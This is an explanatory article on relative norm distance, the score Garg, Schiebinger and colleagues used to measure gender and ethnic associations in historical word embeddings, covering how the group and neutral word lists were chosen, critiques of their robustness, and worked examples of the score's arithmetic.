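# Measuring gender and ethnic associations in word embeddings with relative norm distance

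## What is a word embedding, and why measure social groups in it?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, which a computer program calculates from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. So if the vector for "nurse" is nearer to those for "she" and "mother" than to those for "he" and "father", that reflects how people have written about nurses. Relative norm distance measures how much nearer a list of words, such as the names of occupations, is to one social group's words than to another's. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) introduced this score in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* to trace stereotypes of women and ethnic minorities through a century of American text.

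### From text to vectors

The underlying idea goes back to the 1950s, when linguists noticed that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" both appear near "eye" and "examined". Plain counting already gets surprisingly far with this. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give counts from Wikipedia of how often certain words appear close to one another:

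| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. The vectors for "digital" and "information" are similar, and the one for "cherry" is different, although nobody gave the program any facts about fruit or computers. The full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and most of the entries are zero. The programs word2vec and GloVe produce much shorter vectors, typically a few hundred numbers per word.

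Word2vec, which dates from 2013, learns word vectors by predicting whether two words appeared near each other in a text. In the textbook's example, a recipe contains the words "tablespoon of apricot jam, a". With a window of two words on each side, the real neighbours of "apricot" are "tablespoon", "of", "jam" and "a". The program pairs "apricot" with each of them, and also with words drawn at random from the vocabulary, such as "matrix" or "Tolstoy". All the vectors start out random. For each pair, the program computes the dot product of the two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts the dot product into a probability that the pair is real. A dot product of 0 gives 50%, and a dot product of 2 gives about 88%. Finally, it adjusts the vectors so that "apricot" moves a little towards "jam" and a little away from "Tolstoy".

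After training has repeated this step over billions of words, the vectors change little. Researchers then discard the guesses and keep the vectors. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre of the window and one for when it is a neighbour. Users usually keep the first or add the two together. "Apricot" and "peach" can end up with similar vectors even if they never share a sentence, because both appear near "jam".

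GloVe, from 2014, fits vectors to the table of counts, using ratios of how often words occur together. "Pie" is far more common beside "cherry" than beside "digital", so it helps distinguish those two words, while "the" is common beside both and helps very little. Jurafsky and Martin cite a mathematical result that word2vec also fits a function of the count table, though it never writes the table down.

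The meaning of "near" depends partly on the embedding's settings. With a window of two words, the closest words to "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools, such as "Sunnydale", while with a window of five they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

### Length, distance, cosine and averages

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the table above, "cherry" has a length of about 442, "digital" about 2,371 and "information" about 5,188. Frequent words have longer vectors because their counts are higher.

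Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, which is the length of their difference. Mathematicians call this length a norm, hence the name of the score. On the raw counts, Euclidean distance misleadingly puts "digital" closer to "cherry" (2,404) than to "information" (2,833), because "information" is a very common word and so has a long vector.

Cosine similarity avoids this problem by ignoring length. It is the dot product divided by both lengths, which equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. "Digital" and "information" score 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" score 0.018. Garg and colleagues instead scale every vector to length one and then measure straight-line distance. "Digital" is then about 0.09 from "information" and 1.40 from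 "cherry", which fits the words' meanings.

For two vectors of length one, the distance is exactly √(2(1 − cosine)), so both measures rank pairs of words in the same order. Matsui and Ferrara (2024), in *Word embedding for social sciences*, checked this on 1.5 million random word pairs from an embedding of Google News articles. The correlation between distance and cosine was only −0.357 on the raw vectors, but −0.991 after scaling. (It is negative because distance falls as similarity rises.)

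The last operation is averaging, which means adding several vectors entry by entry and dividing by how many there are. The average over a group's words is the group vector. A single word's vector also reflects things unrelated to the group. The vector for "mother", for example, reflects a lot of talk about children that has little to do with women in general. Averaging it with "she", "woman" and "daughter" dilutes that and keeps what the words have in common. The vectors for men and women still lie close together because both lists describe human beings, as Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, but the gap between them is what matters.

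The average of several length-one vectors is usually shorter than one. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. So distance and cosine correspond exactly for pairs of single words, but only approximately when a group vector is involved.

### Why nobody has to state the stereotype

Counting which words occur together is an unreliable way to find gender associations in text, because writers mention what is unusual and leave out what they take for granted. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) give two examples in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a naive count would associate nursing more with men than with women. Similarly, "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback".

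In the embedding, though, "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male". Its vector reflects all the words that appear near it, and the phrase "male nurse" accounts for only a tiny part of them. If stories about nurses often mention "her shift", "her husband" or a maternity ward, and the same words appear near "she" and "woman" elsewhere, training moves the vectors for "nurse", "she" and "woman" closer together. This can happen even if no sentence in the collection states that nurses are, or should be, women.

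The same thing happens with less factual associations. Durrheim and colleagues trained an embedding on South African newspaper articles containing the word "foreigners" and looked at its 20 nearest neighbours. They found words to do with violence, xenophobia, legality and asylum, and nothing like "exotic", "travel" or "food". These neighbours are some evidence of how newspapers discuss foreigners. But nearness reflects which topics appear together, not how the grammar relates them, so the neighbours don't show who was violent to whom. Some of the articles may well have been reporting attacks on foreigners.

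### Three things people call bias

People use the word "bias" for a pattern in text, a belief and a harm to someone, which causes a lot of confusion in this area.

The pattern in text is a *statistical association*. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explain in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that "bias" in machine learning can mean prior information, with no blame attached. In their harmless opening example, names of flowers lie nearer to pleasant words than names of insects do. Garg and colleagues use "embedding bias" to mean this sort of association, and as another name for their score.

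A *stereotype* is a belief that many members of a group share, such as that scientists are men. Psychologists measure stereotypes with surveys or by timing people's reactions. An association in text can exist without a stereotype. If most nurses in a country are women, accurate reporting alone will put "nurse" near words for women. Text is also an unreliable guide to the facts, because people don't write about things in proportion to how common they are. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) gives the example that text mentions heads more often than kidneys, although kidneys are no less common.

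A *harm* happens to a person, such as a job applicant who is turned away. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues later took the names from that experiment, minus some rare ones, and found that the European American names were nearer to pleasant words in an embedding. The parallel is striking, but calling it a replication required them to assume that nearness to pleasant words can stand in for an interview offer. Employers turned those applicants away without using an embedding, so whether software built on such vectors hurts people is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

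### The two earlier studies, and what was missing

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with the Google News embedding, a word2vec table of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers each. It was famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to ...". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". The team generated many such she–he pairs and had ten crowd workers judge each one. At least half of the judges saw a gender stereotype in pairs such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. The team wanted to remove gender from words like "receptionist" while leaving it in words like "queen".

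Caliskan-Islam and colleagues started from a psychology experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories, on the theory that people are faster when they already associate the categories. They took word lists from those experiments and looked for the same associations in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Their procedure, WEAT, compares two group lists against two contrasting lists of attributes. They reported finding every documented linguistic bias they looked for, including the association of male names with career words and female names with family words. They also found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women and the percentage of women in those jobs. The work appeared in *Science* in 2017 as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically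 from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

Both studies used a snapshot of recent text, so they could show that "engineer" leans towards men, but not whether it leaned further in 1950. Garg and colleagues wanted to trace how such associations had changed. All four were at Stanford: Nikhil Garg, an electrical engineer; Londa Schiebinger, a historian; Dan Jurafsky, a linguist (of the textbook above); and James Zou, who works on biomedical data science and had also been an author of the 2016 analogy paper. Zou told Stanford News that embeddings could serve as "a microscope to study historical changes in stereotypes". Nobody can now survey the Americans of 1910, and systematic surveys of stereotypes are scarce even for later decades, but books from those years survive and can be analysed.

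For this, Garg and colleagues needed a score they could compare across decades. But they used separate embeddings for each decade, and each training run produces its own arbitrary coordinate system, so the 40th number in the 1910 vector for "engineer" is unrelated to the 40th number in the 1990 one. As Matsui and Ferrara explain, other researchers deal with this by rotating one embedding to line up with another, which can be unstable. Garg and colleagues instead measure a word's distances from the men's vector and the women's vector within each decade, and subtract one from the other. Rotating the whole embedding changes neither distance, so the score doesn't depend on the coordinates.

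This makes comparison across decades possible, but the comparison may not be fair. The same score could mean different things in 1910 and 1990, for example because the text collections differ. Geometry alone can't show whether the meaning has changed, which is why Garg and colleagues put so much work into checking the scores against census figures.

### Fixed embeddings in 2026

Word embeddings are old technology by the standards of AI. Large language models have replaced them in most products. These models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds your money get different vectors. Embeddings are still used inside language models, as a lookup table that turns the incoming text into numbers. *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen, 2026) covers 149 papers that proposed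 new embedding methods or variants. The number of these papers per year peaked in 2020 and then dropped sharply. The survey left out applied studies, so the drop doesn't show whether people use embeddings less.

Social scientists still use fixed embeddings. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, accepts that they are no longer the dominant approach but argues that they remain attractive for measurement, because a researcher can average vectors, compare them and list a word's nearest neighbours to see what a result is based on. The vectors inside a language model mix meaning with grammar, punctuation and capital letters, and they differ from layer to layer, so the researcher has to choose a layer and justify the choice. However, a fixed embedding gives a word with several senses only one vector, which blends those senses together.

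Researchers also still use HistWords, the public collection of historical embeddings that Garg and colleagues used. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) uses it to sort English words along a scale from rational to emotional. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (November 2026) lists the 2018 study among the established uses of embeddings in social science, but says that anyone measuring the psychology of the past this way must check the results against expert judgment or outside historical evidence.

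## How are the group words and the neutral words chosen?

To compute a relative norm distance, a researcher needs two lists of group words, one for each social group, and a list of neutral words to compare with them. If the embedding is ready-made, choosing these lists takes most of the effort, and a bad list can produce a convincing but wrong result. Garg and colleagues published all of their lists, so readers can examine each word.

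### Words for men and women

Each gender has 20 words. The men's list has four pronouns ("he", "his", "him" and "himself"), six general nouns ("man", "boy", "male" and their plurals) and ten family words ("father", "son", "brother", "uncle", "nephew" and their plurals). The women's list mirrors it, except that it has "femen" instead of "females", apparently a typo. If the code has the same error, it affects only one word in twenty, so the group vector would hardly change.

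Half the words on each list are about family. The effect of general writing about families should mostly cancel out, because it moves a neutral word closer to both groups. But people write differently about mothers and fathers. A word like "caring" may be closer to the women's list partly because it appears near "mother" and "daughters", regardless of what people write about women at work. Lists made only of pronouns would measure something slightly different.

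### Surnames for ethnic groups

English has no pronouns for ethnic groups, so Garg and colleagues used surnames. They started from a table, compiled by the news site FiveThirtyEight, of how the bearers of each American surname divide by ethnicity. For each group they then did the following:

1. Among the 5,000 most common surnames in the country, they took the 50 with the highest share of bearers in the group.
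2. They added the 50 surnames with the most bearers in the group, which is the surname's total count multiplied by the group's share.
3. From these candidates they kept the 20 that appeared most often, on average, in the text behind the decade embeddings, with a minimum for every decade.

The first step finds distinctive names, the second finds common ones, and the third makes sure each name appears often enough in each decade's text to get a usable vector. The resulting names include Harris, Nelson and Johnson for White Americans; Garcia, Rodriguez and Castro for Hispanic Americans; and Chen, Kim and Singh for Asian Americans.

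The third step has a cost, because it rewards names that are frequent in books for any reason. "Hong" is on the Asian list, and it is also half of "Hong Kong". "Scott", "Martin" and "Lewis" are first names as well as surnames. The embeddings contain only single words in lower case, so all of these uses end up in the same vector. (Differences in how frequent the names are can also distort the score, which is a separate problem.)

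Garg and colleagues left out Black Americans because the procedure produced almost the same list of names for them as for White Americans. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) print the unused list in *Bad Seeds*, and it differs from the White list only in having Howard instead of Nelson. Most people with these names are White.

This means that a study of a century of ethnic stereotypes in America leaves out stereotypes of Black Americans, which is a very large gap. Many Black Americans also have names like Jackson and Williams, so the "White" vector partly reflects text about Black people. The Asian and Hispanic scores therefore compare those groups with Americans who have common English surnames. First names such as Lakisha and Tanisha, which Caliskan and colleagues used, would give separate lists for Black and White Americans, but they are probably too rare in books from 1910 to be much use there.

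The Asian list is mostly Chinese. Fifteen of its 20 names also appear on a list of Chinese surnames that Garg and colleagues made for another test. The other five are Korean (Kim and Cho) or South Asian (Khan, Singh and Shah). The list has no distinctly Japanese or Vietnamese names. Each name counts equally in the average, so the "Asian" vector is three-quarters Chinese and also reflects some text about India and Pakistan. A change in the Asian score during the Second World War, for example, is therefore poor evidence about attitudes to Japanese Americans.

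Antoniak and Mimno measured how well such pairs of lists can separate two groups. In an embedding of Wikipedia articles, they ranked the whole vocabulary along the line between the two lists' average vectors, then compared the average rank of each list. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a higher number means more of the vocabulary lies between the lists. A list of female pronouns and family words scored 0.909 against its male counterpart. The Asian and Chinese surnames scored 0.110, and the Black and White surnames 0.050. Dropping the Black list was the right decision, since any difference between the Black and White vectors would have come from the surnames Howard and Nelson.

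### The neutral words

Garg and colleagues took their list of occupations from the census. The census changed its job categories over the century, so they used a version of the data that sorts every worker into the 1950 categories. They matched these categories to single words by hand. Chemical engineers and electrical engineers both became "engineer", while chemists counted towards both "chemist" and "scientist". They dropped job titles that need two words or reduced them to a vague word like "attendant".

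Garg and colleagues used two main lists of adjectives. The first came from studies published in 1977 and 1990, in which the psychologists Williams and Best asked people how strongly they associated 300 adjectives with men or women. Of these, 230 were frequent enough in the historical embeddings. For analyses that didn't use survey scores, Garg and colleagues used a longer list, mostly from Patrick Gunkel's catalogue *638 Primary Personality Traits*. They also made short lists for particular topics.

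| List | Size | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 76 | Census categories, matched by hand | nurse, engineer, blacksmith |
| Adjectives with survey scores | 230 | Williams and Best | headstrong, fickle, talkative |
| Longer adjective list | several hundred | Mostly Gunkel | honorable, delicate, barbaric |
| Intellect | 28 | Mostly websites, including a thesaurus | logical, astute, venerable |
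| Appearance | 25 | Mostly websites | slim, bald, feeble |
| Outsiders | 20 | None named | devious, barbaric, monstrous |

Some entries are odd. The occupation list includes "retired", "sales" and "student", which are not occupations, and "retired" was among its five most male entries in the Google News embedding. The longer adjective list contains the noun "knowledge", which came out as its most male word for 1950. The outsider list has "monstrous" twice, so that word counts double unless the code removes duplicates. In the appearance list, "feeble" and "healthy" are more about health than looks. None of these would overturn a result based on a long list, but they matter when someone quotes a top ten or a trend based on 20 words.

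### How neutral are they?

Garg and colleagues call a word "neutral" if it doesn't refer to one of the groups by definition. The name is confusing because a neutral word can still have a strong lean. "Nurse" counts as neutral even though it is one of the most female words in the study. They excluded "fireman" and "mailman" because those words refer to men by definition, and so would lean to men even if nobody held any stereotypes about firefighting or delivering mail.

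*Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) uses relative norm distance to compare emoji with light and dark skin tones, but it defines "neutral" differently. Its neutral words are ones that people rate as neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A score on these words measures whether one skin tone is closer to them than the other, so it can't be compared with a score on a list of occupations.

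Garg and colleagues don't follow their own rule consistently. Their occupations include "midwife" and "postmaster". Their 230 adjectives include "masculine", "feminine" and "effeminate". The longer list includes "masculine", "manly", "boyish", "effeminate", "maternal" and "paternal", but not "feminine".

"Maternal" distorts the results most. It was the most female adjective in 1980, in 1990 and in Google News, but it means "like a mother", and "mother" is on the women's list, so this would happen in almost any English text. Readers looking for stereotypes in the 1990 ranking will find it in first place. More surprisingly, "masculine" was the third most female adjective in 1980. One likely reason is that people mostly use the word when discussing gender, so it appears near "feminine", "female" and "women". Words like these can shift an average in either direction without showing what people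 thought of women.

Whether a word is neutral also depends on which groups are being compared. "Effeminate" was among the ten most Asian adjectives of 1950. The word is gendered, but its definition has nothing to do with ethnicity, so this is a legitimate result and informative about how Americans wrote about Asian men. The occupation "smith" can be used to compare men and women, but in Google News it headed the list of White occupations because Smith is a common White surname. Garg and colleagues removed it from their regressions, though it still appears in their published ranking.

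They also removed "conductor", which can mean a train worker or the leader of an orchestra. It ranked among the ten most female occupations in 1970 and 1980, and among the ten most Asian ones in Google News, but because both senses share a single vector, we can't tell which job is responsible for these rankings.

"Mason" can mean a bricklayer, a surname or a Freemason, and it appears in the top ten for both White and Hispanic Americans. Garg and colleagues attribute this overlap to their method. With three groups, they compare a word's distance from one group with its average distance from the other two, so a word that is far from the Asian names can score highly for both of the other groups. They seem to be right, because "photographer" has only one meaning and appears in the same two lists. The surname may still have strengthened the association between "mason" and White Americans.

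Garg and colleagues could have excluded more words on these grounds. "Secretary" topped the list of occupations that leaned further to men than the census figures would suggest, probably because newspapers often write about secretaries of state and defense, most of whom have been men. "Secretary" and "official" were also in the top three on the list of occupations most associated with Asians. News about the Chinese government could easily explain both words, though they may be right that "professor", "scientist" and "physicist", which are also on that list, reflect the "model minority" stereotype of Asian Americans.

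### How much does the choice of words matter?

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this by shrinking the group lists to one word each. They measured the lean of each of 320 professions with ten word pairs, such as she–he, woman–man, mother–father and gal–guy, all in the Google News embedding. They didn't use relative norm distance, but one of their measures compares a profession's cosine similarity to "she" with its cosine similarity to "he". With one word per group and vectors of length one, relative norm distance would always give the same direction as this measure.

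The ten pairs often gave different results. Their agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. Some changes of direction are expected, because many professions have almost no lean. But on average, 69% of the switches from one pair to another also changed a profession's score by more than a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that standard deviation from the scores of 48,088 common words.

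Small changes to the words also had large effects. With the pair she–he, "surgeon" was associated more with men and "surgeons" more with women. Replacing gal–guy with Gal–Guy reduced the agreement to 0.03, perhaps because "Guy" is also a man's name.

Another test used words with a known answer. For 26 animal names such as "lioness" and "rooster", the cosine measure's agreement with the correct sex averaged 0.42 across the word pairs. For 58 words describing stereotypically male or female traits, taken from a 1974 psychological inventory, the average was 0.17. The best pair for the traits was mother–father, at 0.45, while girl–boy did slightly worse than chance. With the pair held fixed, the cosine measure and a closely related measure agreed at 0.83, so the choice of pair mattered much more than the choice between the two formulas.

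Garg and colleagues average 20 words per group, which should greatly reduce the problem that these results suggest for measures of this kind. Each pair defines a direction, for example from "he" to "she". Zhang and colleagues found that the directions of two different pairs have a cosine of 0.5 on average. Suppose that two researchers each average ten directions, and that all 20 directions are different, have length one and have cosines of 0.5 to each other. The squared length of each average is then (10 + 90 × 0.5)/100 = 0.55, and the cosine between the two averages is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. So two lists of ten pairs should agree far better than two single pairs do.

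This only works if both researchers choose the same kind of words, and in practice they don't. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and researchers often didn't explain why they chose a list.

Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers write about women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews, 197,000 of romance novels and 136,000 of history and biography, using 20 random resamples of each collection. For each of six published lists of "female" words, they measured how close the average of its word vectors was to the average for 25 unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying ones in history and biography. Depending on the list, the scholar would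 find either no visible difference between the genres or a large one. Antoniak and Mimno report similar variation in the Google News embedding, so small collections are not the only cause.

There are two reasons to discount this. One of the six lists consists of jobs stereotypically held by women, such as "nanny" and "librarians", and nobody should use it to represent women in general. The test also had no men's list, so shifts that affect both genders didn't cancel out as they would in relative norm distance. Still, the averaging step is the same, and the other five are lists a reasonable researcher would use.

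van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt these experiments from scratch because the original code wasn't public. They too found that different lists of female words gave very different answers. Antoniak and Mimno had also reported that the more similar two lists are, the harder it is to find a single direction that separates them, with a correlation of −0.67 in Wikipedia articles. van der Togt and colleagues saw the same trend in Wikipedia and New York Times articles, but almost none in Goodreads reviews.

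Some of the problems that *Bad Seeds* describes don't apply to relative norm distance. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues matches each female word with a male one, and shuffling the matches can change the result greatly. Relative norm distance averages the vectors of each group's words, so their order doesn't affect the result.

### The authors' reply

Garg and colleagues checked whether their results depended on their word lists. They repeated the comparison with the census using only the 34 occupations they classed as professional, and the relationship was about as strong. They used two different adjective lists. They also repeatedly drew random subsets of the occupations and adjectives (bootstrapping), and the results stayed within a narrow range. They say they didn't tune the lists, which they published with the code.

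These checks are more than most papers in the area offer, and they show that the results don't depend on a few odd occupations. But they change only the neutral words and keep the same 20 words for women and 20 surnames for each ethnic group, which the later experiments found to matter so much. The professional occupations aren't really a new list either, since they all come from the original 76. Bootstrapping has the same limitation because it only resamples the same list, so it can't show what would happen with a list that someone else had written.

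The match with census figures is some evidence that the group words for gender work. The surnames used for ethnic groups need checking more than the gender words do. Rerunning the analysis with separate Chinese, Korean and South Asian surname lists instead of a single Asian list would have shown whether the "Asian" results hold for people without Chinese names.

### What a defensible list needs

A researcher should first write down what the list is supposed to represent, and then remove whatever doesn't fit. Antoniak and Mimno found a published list for "domestic work" that included "mom" and "mum". Anyone who used it to test whether text links women with housework would get a positive result even if the text made no such link, because those words already refer to women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) avoids this problem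 in its list of hateful words. The researchers took words from a hate speech dataset and removed three slurs aimed at women, because those would have tied the list to women. For each male or female word they chose, they also added its opposite.

The two group lists should contain the same kinds of words. Garg and colleagues' gender lists do this well, but their lists for comparing Islam and Christianity don't. The Islam list includes words for rulers or political figures, such as "sultan", "emir" and "ayatollah", while the Christianity list has words like "baptism", "gospel" and "church" and none for rulers. Garg and colleagues measured both lists against words about terrorism, including "war", "military" and "revolution". Rulers appear in news about wars whatever their religion, so some of the difference they found between the religions probably comes from the choice of words.

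Researchers also need to check each word for other meanings, which they can do by looking at its nearest neighbours in the embedding. In historical work they need to do this for every decade, because meanings change. "Queer", one of the 230 adjectives, mostly meant "odd" in 1910.

The most useful test is to repeat the whole analysis with other people's lists of group words, and with one word left out at a time. The result is much more believable if it holds each time; otherwise, the range of answers is the result to report. Antoniak and Mimno also ask researchers to publish every list with its origin and the reasons for choosing it.

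Non-binary people are harder to include. Garg and colleagues restricted their study to men and women, citing "technical limitations", and Antoniak and Mimno warn that treating gender as two extremes can reinforce that view of it. The version of the formula for three ethnic groups would also work for three genders, but the main difficulty is finding suitable words. "They" is the obvious pronoun, but it usually refers to several people or things, so its vector mostly reflects that use. Words like "nonbinary" are specific enough, but they are recent and appear mainly in text about gender itself. A list for non-binary people might work on recent text with plenty of such words. Researchers can't build one for most of the twentieth century, and they should state this limitation.

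Languages with grammatical gender cause a different problem. In Spanish, a male nurse is an "enfermero" and a female nurse an "enfermera", so the rule that excluded "fireman" would exclude a large share of all occupations. Words for objects have a gender too. "Mesa" (table) is feminine, so it appears with "la" and "una", just as "mujer" (woman) does, and may well lean toward women as a result. A researcher could score both forms of each occupation and average the scores, and use a large set of words for objects to estimate how much of the lean comes from grammar alone.

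## How is the score computed, and what does the number mean?

Once the word lists are ready, the calculation takes only a few lines of code, but the result is harder to interpret. A positive score doesn't always mean that a word is more similar to the words for women, and a list can total zero even when every word on it has a strong association, because associations in opposite directions cancel out.

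### The steps

Garg and colleagues compute the score like this:

1. Scale every vector to length one, by dividing each of its numbers by the vector's length.
2. Average the vectors of group one's words to get v1, and those of group two's words to get v2.
3. For each neutral word, with vector x, measure the distance from x to v1 and from x to v2.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first. The word's score is ‖x − v1‖ − ‖x − v2‖, where the double bars mean the length of whatever is between them.
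5. Add up the scores of all the neutral words, or average them.

Group one is men or White Americans, and group two is women or the minority group. The score is a word's distance from group one's vector minus its distance from group two's, so a word closer to the women's vector than to the men's has a positive score.

The paper is inconsistent about how to combine the words' scores in the last step. The equation adds them, but the text describes an average, and the charts over time show averages. The average is more useful because a sum grows with the length of the list. If 76 occupations have an average score of −0.05, their sum is −3.8, but using only half of them would give a sum of about −1.9 from the same embedding.

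As a first step, users download and scale the vectors themselves before running the team's code, *EmbeddingDynamicStereotypes* (nikhgarg, 2017). The decade embeddings were trained only on the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). The paper's description of them as also trained on Google Books is an error, which is corrected in the code's instructions.

### A worked example

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the men's list has two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the women's list has two words, with vectors (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length one. The averages are v1 = (0.9, 0.3) for the men's list and v2 = (0.3, 0.9) for the women's list.

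In this example, "nurse" is at (0.28, 0.96) and "engineer" is at (0.96, 0.28). Subtracting v1 from "nurse" gives (−0.62, 0.66), which has a length of √(0.3844 + 0.4356), or about 0.906. Subtracting v2 from "nurse" gives (−0.02, 0.06), which has a length of about 0.063.

| Word | Distance to men's vector | Distance to women's vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.906 | 0.063 | +0.84 |
| engineer | 0.063 | 0.906 | −0.84 |

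The two scores add up to zero. The scores of two words exactly halfway between the groups would too, so a total of zero can come from either a strongly stereotyped list or a list with no lean.

These scores are close to the maximum. A word's score cannot exceed the distance between v1 and v2, which is 0.849 here, because the straight line from x to v1 is never longer than the path through v2. Scores in real embeddings are much smaller, partly because the vectors for men and women lie close together. In the Google News embedding, the occupations score roughly between −0.15 and +0.15.

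### Which way the sign runs

In the published paper's equation and charts, a positive score means a closer association with women. One sentence in the overview reverses the subtraction. Garg and colleagues describe the score there as "the average distance for women minus the average distance for men", and add that a negative value means the occupations are closer to men. That interpretation agrees with the equation, but subtracting in that order would make the score negative when the occupations are closer to women. The sentence isn't in their preprint.

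The published version has a second error of this kind. Garg and colleagues look at how far each occupation's score departs from the score predicted from census figures, and write that a negative departure means the word is closer to women than expected. It should be a positive departure, as in the preprint.

Neither slip affects the results, but anyone who programs the score from that sentence in the overview will get every sign reversed. Scoring a word whose gender association is known, such as "grandmother", is a quick way to check.

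### Three groups

To compare White, Asian and Hispanic surnames at once, Garg and colleagues subtract a word's distance to one group from its average distance to the other two:

score for group 1 = ½(‖x − v2‖ + ‖x − v3‖) − ‖x − v1‖

A positive score here means that the word is more closely associated with the group being scored. This reverses the sign convention of the two-group formula, in which a positive score means that the word is more closely associated with group two.

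Suppose a word is at distance 1.00 from the White vector, 1.05 from the Hispanic vector and 1.30 from the Asian vector. Its White score is ½(1.05 + 1.30) − 1.00 = +0.175, its Hispanic score is +0.10 and its Asian score is −0.275. The word is closer to the White names than to the Hispanic ones, but it still counts as leaning Hispanic because it is so far from the Asian ones, as with "mason".

The three scores always add up to zero. Each score is 1.5 times the difference between the word's average distance to all three groups and its distance to that group. So if a word moves away from the Asian names and its other two distances stay the same, its White and Hispanic scores both rise. The two-group formula is better for comparing one group with White Americans.

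### What the score is made of

A little algebra shows what the score depends on. Call the two distances d1 and d2. The squared distance between any two vectors x and v is ‖x‖² + ‖v‖² − 2x·v, where x·v is their dot product. Subtracting the squared distance to v2 from the squared distance to v1 cancels ‖x‖² and leaves

d1² − d2² = ‖v1‖² − ‖v2‖² − 2x·(v1 − v2)

The left side equals (d1 − d2)(d1 + d2), and d1 − d2 is the score. Dividing by d1 + d2 gives

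score = [‖v1‖² − ‖v2‖² − 2x·(v1 − v2)] / (d1 + d2)

For "nurse", v1 and v2 both have a squared length of 0.9, so those terms cancel. The dot products are 0.54 with v1 and 0.948 with v2. The top of the fraction is therefore 0.816, the bottom is 0.969, and the result is +0.84, as before.

Because all the word vectors have length one, the dot product x·v1 is the average cosine between the neutral word and the men's words. "Nurse" has cosines of 0.28 and 0.80 with the two men's words, so its x·v1 is 0.54. The last part of the formula therefore compares the word's average similarity to each group, which is what most people would expect the score to measure.

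The squared length ‖v1‖² is the average cosine among the men's words, counting each word's cosine of 1 with itself, so it doesn't depend on the neutral word. In the example, the two men's words have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, so the average over all four pairings is (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.9. This number is near 1 when the words on a list are close together and much lower when they are scattered in many directions.

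The denominator, d1 + d2, varies less. If a group vector has a squared length of 0.4 and the neutral word's average cosine with that group is 0.15, the distance is √(1 + 0.4 − 0.3), or about 1.05. When both distances are near that value, d1 + d2 is a little over 2. If the two squared lengths are also equal, the score is roughly the difference between the two average cosines. A score of +0.05 then means that the word's average cosine is about 0.05 higher with the women's words than with the men's words.

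### Why a scattered list attracts words

When the squared lengths of v1 and v2 differ, the difference shifts the scores of almost all words in the same direction. For example, a word with an average cosine of 0.3 with both groups doesn't lean towards either by that measure. If the men's words are close together, with ‖v1‖² = 0.9, and the women's words are more scattered, with ‖v2‖² = 0.5, the word's distances are √(1 + 0.9 − 0.6) = 1.14 and √(1 + 0.5 − 0.6) = 0.95. Its score is +0.19, so it seems to lean towards women.

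The word vectors all have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. Averaging scattered words gives a short vector, which lies inside the sphere near its centre. The centre is exactly 1 away from every word, while two unrelated words are about 1.41 apart. A group vector near the centre is therefore fairly close to every word.

Almost every word in one gender list has a counterpart in the other, so the two lists' vectors are probably spread out to a similar degree. The surname lists mix different kinds of names, so their spreads are less likely to match.

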